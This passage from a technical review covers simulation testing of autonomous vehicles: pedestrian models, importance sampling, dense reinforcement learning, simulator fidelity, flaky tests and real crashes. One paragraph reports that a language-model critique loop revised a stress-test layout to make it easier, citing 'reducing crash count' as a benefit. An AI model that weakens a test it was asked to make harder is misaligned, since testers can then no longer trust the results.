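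This is good evidence that the agents reproduce the kind of encounter in the recordings, but weaker evidence about fatal mistakes, because the agents learned mainly how people escape danger. The pedestrian and the car both lose points for a collision, so they cooperate to avoid one. A pedestrian who jumps clear could hide a fault in the car's software, just as frightened people in some crowd simulations can hide a robot's faults by making room for it. The study did not test any driving software. Pu and colleagues suggest keeping their pedestrian and replacing their car with the system under test, but the pedestrian learned to respond to a car that also tries to avoid the collision.

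### Scenarios proposed by language models

Language models can describe situations that no recording contains. In *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026), one language model proposes a test layout, a second criticises it, and the first revises it. A simulator then runs the layout. If the robot does badly, the program prompts for similar layouts; otherwise, it prompts for different ones. The whole system runs on a laptop.

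A simulated robot had to visit numbered tiles in a circular room without hitting obstacles. The researchers ran each of 512 layouts from the language models 50 times, and did the same with two sets of random layouts. The robot failed more often and hit more obstacles in the layouts from the language models. One recurring problem was a dense cluster of obstacles near the starting point.

The comparison doesn't show how much the language models' ideas contributed. Their layouts usually had the maximum of 10 obstacles and 20 tiles, and some exceeded the obstacle limit, while the random layouts had 1 to 20 tiles and often fewer obstacles. Random layouts with 10 obstacles and 20 tiles would have been a fairer comparison.

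Criticism and revision can also defeat the purpose of a test. One revised layout had fewer obstacles near the start, and its description listed "reducing crash count" as a benefit. Collisions fell from 144 to 89 in 50 runs, although the robot ran out of time more often.

Hodge and colleagues used stationary obstacles and no pedestrians, so their study provides no evidence that language models can invent realistic human mistakes. They validated the method only in simulation and left moving hazards to future work.

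### Rare mistakes and ordinary data

Random noise spread evenly over all actions doesn't reproduce systematic mistakes, so a realistic pedestrian model has to specify which mistakes people make and when. Because data on dangerous mistakes are scarce, the detailed models rely on data from ordinary crossings, or from conflicts that people mostly survived, so their most dangerous behaviour is extrapolated.

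The extrapolation is reasonable if rare mistakes are extreme versions of common ones. Wang, Dogar and colleagues take this view, since the dangerous encounters they simulate come from the same variation in perception, decisions and walking as the safe ones. This is plausible for misjudged gaps, because a pedestrian relies on the same eyesight whether they misjudge the car's arrival by half a second or by two seconds.

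A model fitted to attentive pedestrians can greatly underestimate dangerous crossings because it leaves out people who never look. Suppose such a model predicts that one crossing in a million will be in front of a car too close to stop. If one person in 1,000 crosses without looking, and a car is that close 10% of the time, the real figure is at least one in 10,000. The model would be wrong by a factor of at least 100, even though it describes the other 99.9% of people perfectly. Drunk pedestrians, children playing, and people who step out on purpose to see whether a driverless car will stop create the same problem.

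Pu and colleagues found that their agents improved little after learning from about 200 recorded encounters, and concluded that 336 were enough. This result shows that more encounters of the same kind would add little, but it gives no information about behaviour missing from all the recordings.

Virtual reality lets researchers deliberately create dangerous situations without physical danger to participants. Because they can't be hit by a car, participants may take risks that they would avoid on a real road. The experiments are also too small to catch very rare mistakes. A mistake that people make once in 100,000 crossings has a 93% chance of not appearing in 7,200 trials. Researchers can provoke such mistakes, for instance by giving participants a phone message to answer at the kerb. This would show how distracted people cross, but researchers would need other data to estimate how many people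 are distracted.

Accident records have the advantage of documenting mistakes that really happened. One system that Hodge and colleagues review uses language models to turn crash reports and road diagrams into simulated scenarios. Testers can use such reports to decide which mistakes to include, but the reports omit everyone who made the same mistake and crossed safely.

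## Estimating crash rates with traffic made more dangerous on purpose

*Importance sampling*, which Londner and Moss used for aircraft encounters, lets a tester provoke crashes and still estimate a crash rate. The more the simulation exaggerated the causes of a crash, the less that crash counts toward the estimate. Engineers at the University of Michigan have applied this method to streams of simulated traffic, and claim to need at most a thousandth of the usual number of tests.

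### Weighting each run

Let x stand for everything the actors do in one run, and p(x) for its probability under the behaviour distribution. The crash rate per run is

P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) p(x),

where the sum covers every possible x. A plain simulation draws runs from p and counts the share that end in a crash. The tester can instead draw runs from another distribution, q, in which dangerous behaviour is more common. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

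P(crash) = Σ P(crash | x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × q(x).

The crash rate is now an average over runs drawn from q, where each run that crashes counts as its weight, p(x)/q(x), and every other run counts as zero. The method requires q(x) to be above zero for every x that is possible under p and can lead to a crash. If q never produces a driver who swerves back into the lane he has just left, the estimate omits the crashes he would have caused, and weighting can't correct for this.

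Suppose each run has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash. The relative error of a plain estimate is about one divided by the square root of the number of crashes, so an error of 10% requires 100 crashes, or about 100 million runs. If q raises the chance to one in a hundred and every crash has a weight of 1/10,000, then 10,000 runs produce about 100 crashes. The estimate is again one in a million (100 × 1/10,000 ÷ 10,000), with the same 10% error.

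Weights are rarely so uniform. A run in traffic consists of many choices, and its weight is the product of p/q over all of them. Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between two harmless manoeuvres, which have probabilities of 50% each under p but 60% and 40% under q. Each choice multiplies the weight by 0.83 or 1.25, which adds noise without producing more crashes. The number of runs needed for a given precision grows by about 4% per choice, which amounts to a third more runs after seven choices and about 12 million times as many after 400.

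### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Suppose that every crash in the first example starts with one particular mistake, and that real people make it ten times as often as they would under p. The true crash rate is then ten in a million. The tester still sees about 100 crashes in 10,000 runs, because q determines how often the simulated people make the mistake. Each crash should have a weight of 1/1,000, but the tester calculates 1/10,000 from the mistaken p. The estimate is one in a million, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.2 in a million. A hundred times as many runs would narrow the interval to between 0.98 and 1.02 in a million, but it would still be centered on the wrong value.

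The interval covers only random sampling error. If p is wrong, plain simulation from it would give the same wrong answer, though it would take much longer to produce an interval as narrow. Importance sampling makes the error easier to correct. If the tester has stored what every actor did, she can recalculate the weights with a better p without repeating the simulations, as long as q covered the behaviour in question.

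### Traffic that turns hostile for a moment

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) explains why testers might want a probability instead of a proof that a car always behaves correctly. If a car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck, it is hard to say whether it has behaved correctly. The paper proposes estimating how often a measure such as time to collision falls below a safe limit in standard traffic.

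Most importance-sampling methods could handle only short scenes with a few vehicles, such as one car cutting in front of another. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan and colleagues, 2021) extended importance sampling to continuous highway traffic by changing very few of the surrounding vehicles' choices. In its *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, these vehicles drive normally except at critical moments, when one of them may do something dangerous. Feng and colleagues justify using one vehicle at a time by noting that 91.5% of fatal injuries in US traffic crashes in 2018 occurred in crashes involving one or two vehicles.

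The data on normal driving came from two Michigan projects that had fitted cars with cameras and recorders. After filtering for dry highways, daylight and speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second, about 186 million data points remained, including about 14,000 lane changes. Each simulated vehicle chooses among 33 actions every second: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration or braking. The probability of each action is how often recorded vehicles took it when in a similar position.

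At every step, the program calculates the *criticality* of each action open to each nearby vehicle. This is the action's normal probability multiplied by the probability that it would lead to a crash with the car under test. The vehicle with the highest total is the one that may turn dangerous. For example, suppose a vehicle beside the car has three options:

| Action | Normal probability | Chance that it leads to a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
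|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.417 | 0.0024 |
| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.00002 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| Carry on | 0.989 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 | 2 |

Half the time, the program draws the action from the normal probabilities. Otherwise, it draws in proportion to criticality, so cutting in is five times as likely as braking. The normal draws are a precaution in case the program underestimates the danger of an action. If carrying on could cause a crash despite a criticality of zero, the test would still produce it, with a weight of 2.

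The reactions of the car under test aren't known in advance, so the program uses a *surrogate model*, a stand-in for the car. Feng and colleagues built theirs from standard formulas for following other vehicles and changing lanes. They tested two simulated cars, one based on similar formulas and one trained by reinforcement learning. Vehicles near the cars made roughly 350 to 380 manoeuvres per mile, and the program altered only five to seven of them.

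Each test covered 400 metres. The researchers counted how many tests they needed before the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate. In plain simulation, this takes about 30 crashes. The new method took about 500 times fewer tests than plain simulation for the first car (87,400 instead of 43.9 million) and about 6,000 times fewer for the second (23,200 instead of 141 million). On a 500-core computer, plain simulation took 19 hours for the first car and 65 hours for the second, while the new method took minutes or seconds.

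The speed-up is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the tests of the second car with three different mixtures, the average number of tests needed ranged from 2,270 to 9,400, well below the 23,200 behind the headline figure. For the first car, the averages ranged from 114,000 to 185,000, above the headline figure.

### The curse of rarity

The 2021 method used hand-made rules to decide when and how a vehicle should behave dangerously. Training a neural network to decide this is difficult because dangerous events are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them, and the amount of data a network needs grows steeply as the events become rarer. Liu and Feng (2022) call this problem the *curse of rarity* in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*.

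Training adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that seems to improve its results, averaged over many examples. Moments of uneventful driving contribute nothing to this direction on average, but each adds random noise. Suppose 70 of 10,000 moments matter, each of those shifts the parameters 0.5 units in the right direction, and every moment adds noise with a standard deviation of 1. The useful shifts total 35 units, which are hidden by the noise from all 10,000 moments, with its standard deviation of 100. Training on only the 70 that matter reduces the noise to about 8.4, making the useful shift easy to detect.

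Liu and Feng prove a general version of this. If a share ρ of the data carries all the useful information, and those data are no noisier than the rest, training on them alone reduces the variance to at most ρ times its former value without changing the average. Deciding which data matter is the hard part. Crashes alone aren't enough, because the network must also learn from near misses. Even in a run that ends in a crash, the first several seconds may be irrelevant.

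Liu and Feng argue that driving suffers from both the curse of rarity and the better-known *curse of dimensionality*, the explosive growth in the number of possible situations as more vehicles, roads and kinds of weather are included. They argue that each problem makes the usual remedy for the other fail. Importance sampling, the usual remedy for rarity, breaks down when there are many variables, as in the example of the 400 choices. Deep learning can handle many variables but needs plenty of informative examples, which are scarce when crashes are rare.

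### Training on the critical moments alone

Feng, Sun and colleagues applied this reasoning in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, which made the cover of *Nature* in March 2023. Their method removes the uncritical moments from each training run and joins those that remain, so it can link the run's result directly to the moments that could have affected it.

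The researchers first trained a network simply to cause crashes. It controlled the eight vehicles nearest the car under test and chose an action for each of them every tenth of a second. It earned 20 points for a crash and none otherwise. With dense learning, which discarded 99.3% of the time steps, the network learned to raise the crash rate. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same settings made no progress. In one of the resulting crashes, three vehicles boxed the car in. One cut in front, another moved over from behind on the left, and a third accelerated from behind on the right.

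Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward. A network rewarded for every crash may keep causing the same kind, and the estimate would miss the others. Feng and colleagues therefore penalised each crash in training according to its weight. A crash has a large weight if the test traffic produces it too rarely compared with normal traffic, so the network earns the most reward by making all the important kinds of crash common. The network controls only how likely the most critical vehicle is to make its dangerous manoeuvre, and all other vehicles drive normally.

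The training examples came from a fixed policy. When the researchers let the network generate its own examples instead, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

The table shows how many tests each method needed to reach the 30% precision used in the 2021 study. The last two rows are from trials with a real car.

| Setting | Tests in normal traffic | Tests in trained traffic | Times fewer |
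|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

In simulation, the speed-up is no greater than the 6,000-fold figure reported in 2021, but the method now works on long trips and at a busy roundabout. It also made testing a second simulated car about 1,000 times faster without retraining. These ratios exclude the computing needed to train the network.

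The researchers checked the weighted results against plain simulation for the two-lane highway. The trained traffic caused a crash in about one test in 310, compared with one in 6.3 million in normal traffic. After weighting, the overall crash rates and the rates for different types of crash agreed within the precision of the experiment. That precision is limited for the rarer types, because 234 million plain tests would have produced only about 37 crashes at the normal rate, compared with roughly 10,000 in the trained traffic.

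### A real car among virtual vehicles

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running Autoware, the driving system from the zebra-crossing study. It drove on a four-kilometre highway track at the American Center for Mobility and on the urban track at Mcity, the University of Michigan's test site. The other vehicles existed only in a traffic simulator. A computer synchronised the simulator with the car's movements, so the car and the virtual vehicles reacted to each other. If the car failed to avoid a virtual vehicle that cut in, the computer recorded a crash without anyone being hurt.

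These trials included the real car's steering, brakes and delays, which a simulation may model inaccurately. The other drivers were still computer models, so the trials provide no new evidence about how people drive.

The speed-up of more than 100,000 is also harder to check than the simulated results, because nobody could drive a real car through 25 million tests to see whether the two methods agree. With only 156 tests, there is little chance of seeing a rare kind of crash that the network did not learn to provoke, and missing it would not widen the confidence interval.

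### Unbiased compared with what?

Feng and colleagues call their estimates unbiased, meaning that they have the same long-run average as estimates from plain simulation of normal traffic. They also say that results in the simulated normal traffic can represent a car's real-world safety, because they built that traffic from recorded driving. Importance sampling can't test this second claim, which depends on p.

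In the 2021 study, the speeds and gaps in the simulated traffic were very similar to those in the recordings. Two standard traffic models, fitted to data from Virginia and Shanghai, produced patterns that were much less natural. This is good evidence that the simulation reproduces ordinary driving, but two simulations could have the same typical gaps and very different rates of reckless lane changes.

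The recordings probably contain hardly any crashes. The recorders took ten readings a second, so if each data point is one reading from one car, 186 million points are about 5,200 hours of driving. At the speeds the researchers selected, that is between 230,000 and 460,000 miles. They give the average distance between accidents for human drivers on US highways as 479,000 miles. The model's crashes therefore have to come from actions that were almost always harmless when real drivers took them.

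The simulations leave out some dangerous actions. No simulated vehicle in either study brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared, though an ordinary car can brake about twice as hard on a dry road. A manoeuvre that never occurred in the recordings has a probability of zero, so its criticality, which is its probability multiplied by its danger, is also zero. The 2021 recordings also include no rain or darkness. The researchers nevertheless compared their first simulated car, which had an accident every 513,000 miles, with the human figure of 479,000 miles and judged the two similarly safe. If the human figure includes driving at night and in the wet, the comparison favours the simulated car.

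Liu and Feng warn that errors in modelled behaviour create gaps between simulation and reality, and that even a small absolute error in a model can matter greatly when a dangerous action has a probability of about one in a million. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, observe that the available recordings often contain only typical behaviour. They use a theory of bounded rationality to estimate how likely rarer behaviour is, which replaces some of the missing data with assumptions about how drivers choose.

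More recordings would help. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time* (2023), from CCAT, a transport research centre that helped fund the *Nature* study, reports that sensors at intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit record the speed and direction of everyone from drivers to pedestrians. Fixed sensors can record far more people than a small fleet of cars, including people who would never volunteer for a driving study.

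Wrong weights matter little for finding faults. *A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning as evidence that learning methods can actively expose failures.

### When the surrogate differs from the real system

Unlike a poor behaviour distribution, a poor surrogate model in theory only makes the test slower, because the weights correct for whatever distribution q the program samples from. In practice, it can also make an estimate appear to have converged before it has.

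Suppose the true crash rate is one in a million runs, and half the crashes come from a fault that the surrogate doesn't have. The test raises the frequency of the other crashes to one in a hundred runs, so each has a weight of 1/20,000. Crashes from the missing fault occur only when the program draws from normal driving, which it does half the time, so their frequency is one in four million runs and each has a weight of 2. In 10,000 runs, there is a 99.75% chance that none of them occurs. The tester then reports a rate of about 0.5 in a million, half the true value, with a narrow confidence interval. In the remaining 0.25% of cases, a single crash from the missing fault raises the estimate to about 200 in a million. The average over all possible experiments is still correct, because these rare, large overestimates offset the usual underestimates.

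One remedy is to correct the surrogate during the test. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) uses dense reinforcement learning to adapt the traffic during testing. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025), by Yang, Xu and colleagues, including Feng, presents a more general method. The researchers trained a neural network on a surrogate to predict which starting situations would end in failure, used it to choose tests for a different system, and retrained it on the results after every 5,000 tests.

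The systems came from three simple simulated tasks, none of which involved driving. In one, three predators chase a prey; in another, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding; in the third, a two-legged robot walks over pits and stumps. The network's *average precision* is 1 if it ranks every failure above every success. After 150,000 tests, retraining had raised this from 0.08 to 0.16 for the predators, from 0.12 to 0.59 for the landmarks and from 0.18 to 0.27 for the walker. The original surrogate ranked failures poorly in all three tasks, and retraining improved it greatly only in the landmark task.

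Retraining can also narrow the search. In the predator task, with a fifth of tests drawn at random from normal situations, retraining raised the share of flagged situations that were failures from 6% to 25%. But it lowered the share of all failures that the network flagged from 56% to 24%. In the walker task without the random tests, the retrained network flagged only about 4% of failures. The program would never test the other 96%, so an estimated failure rate would leave them out.

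For testers who can't run so many tests, Yang and colleagues combined three existing predictors and adjusted only the weight given to each. After 10,000 tests, this worked better than retraining one network. In the landmark task, its average precision was 0.54, compared with 0.21 for the retrained network. However, one of the three predictors had learned from the system under test. The experiment shows that the method can pick out a good predictor if the tester already has one, which is unlikely with a new car.

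The study measures how well the method finds and predicts failures, but does not check whether it estimates the failure rate correctly. Yang and colleagues warn that a poor initial surrogate may slow the method down in very complex systems.

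## Whether simulated failures happen outside the simulator

A surrogate model replaces the car under test, and the simulator replaces everything around it, including the road surface, the pull of a slight hill and the camera images. If the simulator represents these surroundings badly, it can produce collisions that couldn't happen on a real street and miss ones that could. Researchers have looked for such errors by repeating simulated tests with a real car, running the same test in two simulators, and running it many times in one simulator. Real road accidents provide another check, because a good set of simulated actors should be able to reproduce them.

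### From the simulator to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues tested a Lincoln MKZ running Apollo, an open-source driving system. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian walked into the road, hesitated and then walked on. The researchers built a virtual copy of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, from laser scans and photographs. They varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasted. A run was unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other, which is only 0.4 metres more than the distance from the car's centre to its front bumper.

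About 2% of 1,294 simulated tests were unsafe. The researchers chose seven tests to repeat at the real site, where a motorised platform pulled a dummy across the road.

| Result in simulation | Tests | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but with settings close to those of unsafe tests | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Safe, with settings far from those of unsafe tests | 2 | 5 | 0 |

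The car hit the dummy in one of the five unsafe runs in the first row. Of the 15 runs of tests that were safe in simulation, 14 were also safe on the track.

If results in the simulator were unrelated to results on the track, a split this uneven would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation overstates the evidence because it treats the runs as independent, although eight of them repeat the same two tests. The simulator evidently helped the researchers choose where to look for failures. But the 95% confidence interval for 5 out of 8 is about 24% to 91%, so the study can't establish what share of simulated failures also happen outside the simulator.

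In individual tests, the closest distance between the car and the pedestrian often varied a lot. In one test, they stayed at least 5.85 metres apart in simulation but came within 1.94 metres in one track run. In another, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres over five track runs.

The track equipment caused some of this. The platform couldn't start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so a person watched a countdown and started it by hand. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues simulated four track runs five times each, using the actual timings. The simulated paths were still much closer to one another than to the real one. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator didn't accurately model the effect of driving slightly uphill. The researchers list other possible causes, such as errors in the car's starting position, sparser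 laser data in the simulator, and different computers running Apollo. They conclude that the simulator was not yet accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

They also replayed the logs of the six unsafe track runs to find the causes. In four, Apollo seemed to alternate between giving way and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it first failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. The same test was also unsafe in a second run, probably because of a planning fault. A test can therefore fail in the simulator and the real world for different reasons, so fixing the simulated fault may leave the real one in place.

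Track evidence is scarce because gathering it takes a lot of labour. Eight people needed half a day to set up this one junction and another half day for about 25 runs. Some supporting evidence comes from other machines. Two research groups reproduced simulated swarm crashes with small real drones, and Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed faults in a robot's navigation software.

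These trials don't test whether the simulated actors behave realistically. The dummy at GoMentum followed a programmed path, and the real car in the Michigan trials drove among virtual vehicles. They can show that a real car fails when someone hesitates in the road for 2.7 seconds, but not whether people do that.

### One test, two simulators

Running a test in a second simulator is much cheaper than a physical test. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg and colleagues (2020) used two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, to test a system that warns drivers about pedestrians but doesn't brake. They kept the scene as plain as they could, with a straight road and no buildings. In each simulator, a genetic search produced 400 dangerous encounters between a car and a pedestrian. An encounter counted as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. They then ran each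 set in the other simulator.

| Where the search ran | Unsafe encounters | Still unsafe in the other simulator | Safe encounters that became unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) | 38 of 171 |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) | 0 of 164 |

The verdict changed for 47% of the encounters transferred from PreScan but only 6% of those from Pro-SiVIC. A developer who tried the transfer in only one direction could be alarmed or reassured, depending on which simulator they started with.

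In 106 of the 151 PreScan encounters that became safe, the car and pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45, they still came close, but the system detected the pedestrian. The two simulators look different. PreScan's pedestrian is a man who swings his arms as he runs, while Pro-SiVIC's is a woman who pumps hers like a sprinter, in front of mountains that hide the horizon. The warning system also missed about a fifth of the messages from Pro-SiVIC, so the researchers ran each Pro-SiVIC encounter 20 times and used the most common result.

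The explanations for the failures also differed between the simulators. In PreScan, most unsafe encounters involved a car travelling faster than 68 kilometres per hour, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction and speed mattered most. The only finding common to both was that the system failed whenever the car was travelling at 72 kilometres per hour or more.

Search methods probably make such disagreements more common, because a search keeps whatever fails in the simulator it is using, including failures that depend on that simulator's quirks. This is a reason to trust a collision found using an adversarial actor less than one that occurred in random traffic.

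Borg and colleagues argue that if results don't carry over to a second simulator, it would be too optimistic to expect them to carry over to the real world. They recommend relying mainly on results that hold in several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) also builds on the idea that a test is more reliable if two simulators give the same result. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) provides some evidence for this, reporting that two general-purpose simulators together predicted the failures of a lane-keeping system better than either did alone. However, the predicted failures were on a *digital twin*, a detailed virtual copy of a particular vehicle, so the predictions were checked against a third simulation.

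Keeping only the failures on which simulators agree can also discard realistic ones. For example, if only one simulator models the glare of a low sun, a car blinded by glare will fail in that simulator but not in the other, even though the failure is the more realistic result. Two simulators can also share a mistake, especially if the tester uses the same badly modelled pedestrians in both. When simulators disagree, it is better to investigate, ideally on a track, than to drop the test.

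### The same test again in the same simulator

Engineers can replay a failed run from its seed only if the simulator always produces the same run from the same seed. The tree search in adaptive stress testing also requires this.

*On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the driving simulator CARLA gives the same result when a test is repeated. CARLA runs on a game engine, which splits up its calculations to run fast, so their order can vary. The researchers gave cars and pedestrians fixed routes through a T-junction and ran each of six tests 1,000 times. They accepted deviations of up to 1 centimetre from the average path. Tests with only pedestrians were almost perfectly repeatable, but in a test where a car hit a pedestrian, the deviation reached 59 centimetres.

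Deviations stayed within 1 centimetre only when the computer ran at no more than 75% of capacity and the researchers ignored everything after a collision. In one test, a car strayed from its usual path about five seconds after a collision it was not involved in.

Such errors are easy to miss. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical and three were off by about 10 centimetres. At that rate, a tester who repeats a run 100 times has a 74% chance of seeing no deviation.

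A few centimetres may not matter unless they change a test's verdict. A test is *flaky* if it passes on some runs and fails on others although nothing has changed. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) measured how often this happened. Amini and colleagues generated 1,000 random tests for each of four combinations of simulator, driving software and test design, and 100 for a fifth, slower combination, then ran every test ten times. The table gives the percentage of tests whose verdict changed, for each requirement.

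| Simulator and driving software | Stay in lane | Keep away from other vehicles | Keep away from pavements and objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, its own controller | 6.0 | 6.6 | 16.3 | 4.0 |
| CARLA, Pylot | 1.2 | 6.4 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA, Transfuser | 40 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| BeamNG, its own controller | 66.9 | 74.4 | 32.8 | 22.7 |
| BeamNG, same controller on an empty single-lane road | 0.9 | – | – | – |

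The last two rows use the same simulator and controller, so the rate evidently depends heavily on what else is in the scene, which is a problem for tests with many interacting actors. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its tests were flaky, near the bottom of this range.

More recent work also found large differences between simulators. *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, 2025) found that 31.3% of benchmark scenarios were potentially flaky in CARLA, but none were in a simpler simulator called MetaDrive. A longer follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, put the figures at 43.6% for CARLA and 0.3% for MetaDrive. The rule against hitting other vehicles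 was among those most affected in CARLA. The comparison doesn't show that MetaDrive is the better simulator, because MetaDrive had no pedestrians or cyclists and was tested with different driving software.

This problem may have affected several CARLA experiments on simulated actors. For example, it may help explain why the York researchers' car failed less often with one planted fault than with none.

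The researchers in the 2022 study discarded flaky tests, but Amini and colleagues advise against this. They watched videos of 40 flaky tests and found only one in which the simulation became physically impossible, when the street vanished from under the car. In 11 others, a vehicle became unstable, for example by spinning on the spot. The remaining 28 showed ordinary differences, such as a car that hit another vehicle on some runs and just missed it on others. Real traffic varies like this too, so a system that avoids a collision only on some runs has a weakness that engineers should know about.

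Repeating each test reveals more of these weaknesses. Amini and colleagues tested Pylot and found that the car came too close to another vehicle in 19 tests when they ran each test once, and in 66 when they ran each ten times. A test that fails on 10% of runs has a 65% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. But the share of failing runs can't be used to estimate what would happen on a road, because the variation comes from the timing of a computer's calculations, not from anything measured in traffic.

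### Tempe: an ordinary actor and an unusual label

The woman killed in Tempe in 2018 was walking across the road, pushing a bicycle. A tester could reproduce her movements simply by letting simulated pedestrians cross away from crosswalks.

Whether the car would then have failed depends on what data the simulator gives it. Many simulators supply the driving software with each actor's exact type and position, so the software doesn't have to recognise objects. With the woman correctly labelled as a pedestrian, Uber's software might well have passed such a test. To reproduce the failure, the tester would have needed simulated sensor data of a person with a bicycle at night, realistic enough to make the software change its classification of her.

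A simpler test might have exposed another of the faults. According to the NTSB's final report, the software delayed braking for one second after it detected the emergency. Uber had added this delay because false alarms were making the car brake. Even a crudely modelled pedestrian would have triggered the delay by appearing late enough.

Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving. For the investigation, the manufacturer, Volvo, simulated the crash with that system switched on and varied the woman's movements in 20 ways. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product, but varying her movements made the result less dependent on luck than a single exact replay would have been.

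### San Francisco: what happened after the collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The car braked but still hit her before stopping. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's January 2024 report included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore tried to move out of the traffic, which would usually be reasonable after a minor bump.

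Few of the actor models described so far could have produced this, since many simulated pedestrians can't fall. More importantly, tests often end at the first contact, and Chance and colleagues recommend stopping there because CARLA becomes unreliable afterwards. That is sound advice for measuring how well a car avoids collisions, but such a test would have ended before the dragging began.

The other actors largely caused the first impact. The dragging happened because the car's perception failed, which led to the wrong response. A tester could have looked for that failure without simulating the human driver, by starting a run with the car stationary and a person partly underneath it, and checking that the car didn't move.

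Most developers could not have relied on random traffic to produce the event. When Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, it estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 million to 100 million miles. A tester would need 30 million to 300 million miles for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The simulator would also have to allow pedestrians to end up under a car.

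### Santa Monica: the speed before the child appeared

Testers often simulate a child running out from between queued cars, as the nine-year-old did in Santa Monica in January 2026. Waymo's account suggests that its car perceived her and reacted quickly. The company said the car slowed from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14.

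That comparison begins with both drivers at the same speed. A careful person might have driven more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school, and NHTSA's question about "appropriate caution" concerns this. Small differences in speed matter a lot here because braking distance grows with the square of speed. With steady braking, a car slowing from 17 to 6 miles per hour covers almost the same distance as a car stopping from 16. The child might still have run into the stationary car, but that would probably have hurt her less.

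An actor model would have produced this collision easily, but the monitor would have determined whether the engineers treated it as a failure. If the monitor checked only whether the car braked as hard as it could once the child was visible, the car would probably have passed.

### Replaying fatal crashes with a different driver

Developers also use accidents to argue that their cars would have done better. In 2021, John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo published simulations based on 72 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. They reconstructed each crash and replaced one of the people involved with Waymo's driving software. The software replaced the driver who had started the crash in 52 simulations and the one who had to respond in 39.

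The software avoided every crash in the first role. This is less impressive than it sounds, because many fatal crashes begin with speeding, drunk driving or running a red light, and the software is designed to do none of these. In the second role, it avoided 32 of the 39 crashes and made four less severe. In the other three, another vehicle hit the simulated car from behind, and the software made no difference.

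These are *counterfactual* results, meaning claims about what would have happened if one thing had been different. They depend on correctly reconstructing everyone's position and speed, which is hard to do from the records of a fatal crash. They also depend on how the other people react once the software has changed the situation. If a simulated driver only follows the reconstructed path, he won't brake when the Waymo car slows in front of him or swerve into it.

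The choice of crashes also favours the software. All 72 were crashes involving human drivers, so they can be used to test whether the software avoids human mistakes, but they may not reveal new mistakes it would make. Cruise could have run its software through the same 72 crashes without learning how the software would behave with someone trapped under the car.

Waymo tested its own software in its own simulator, and no outside group seems to have repeated the work. The closest thing to an external check is a 2024 study of insurance claims from real streets, though Waymo employees conducted it with the insurer Swiss Re. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than expected for human drivers. That is too few miles to test the claim about fatal crashes, because at the national death rate for 2013, human drivers would have caused only about 0.3 deaths over that distance.

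## What simulated tests can support in a safety case

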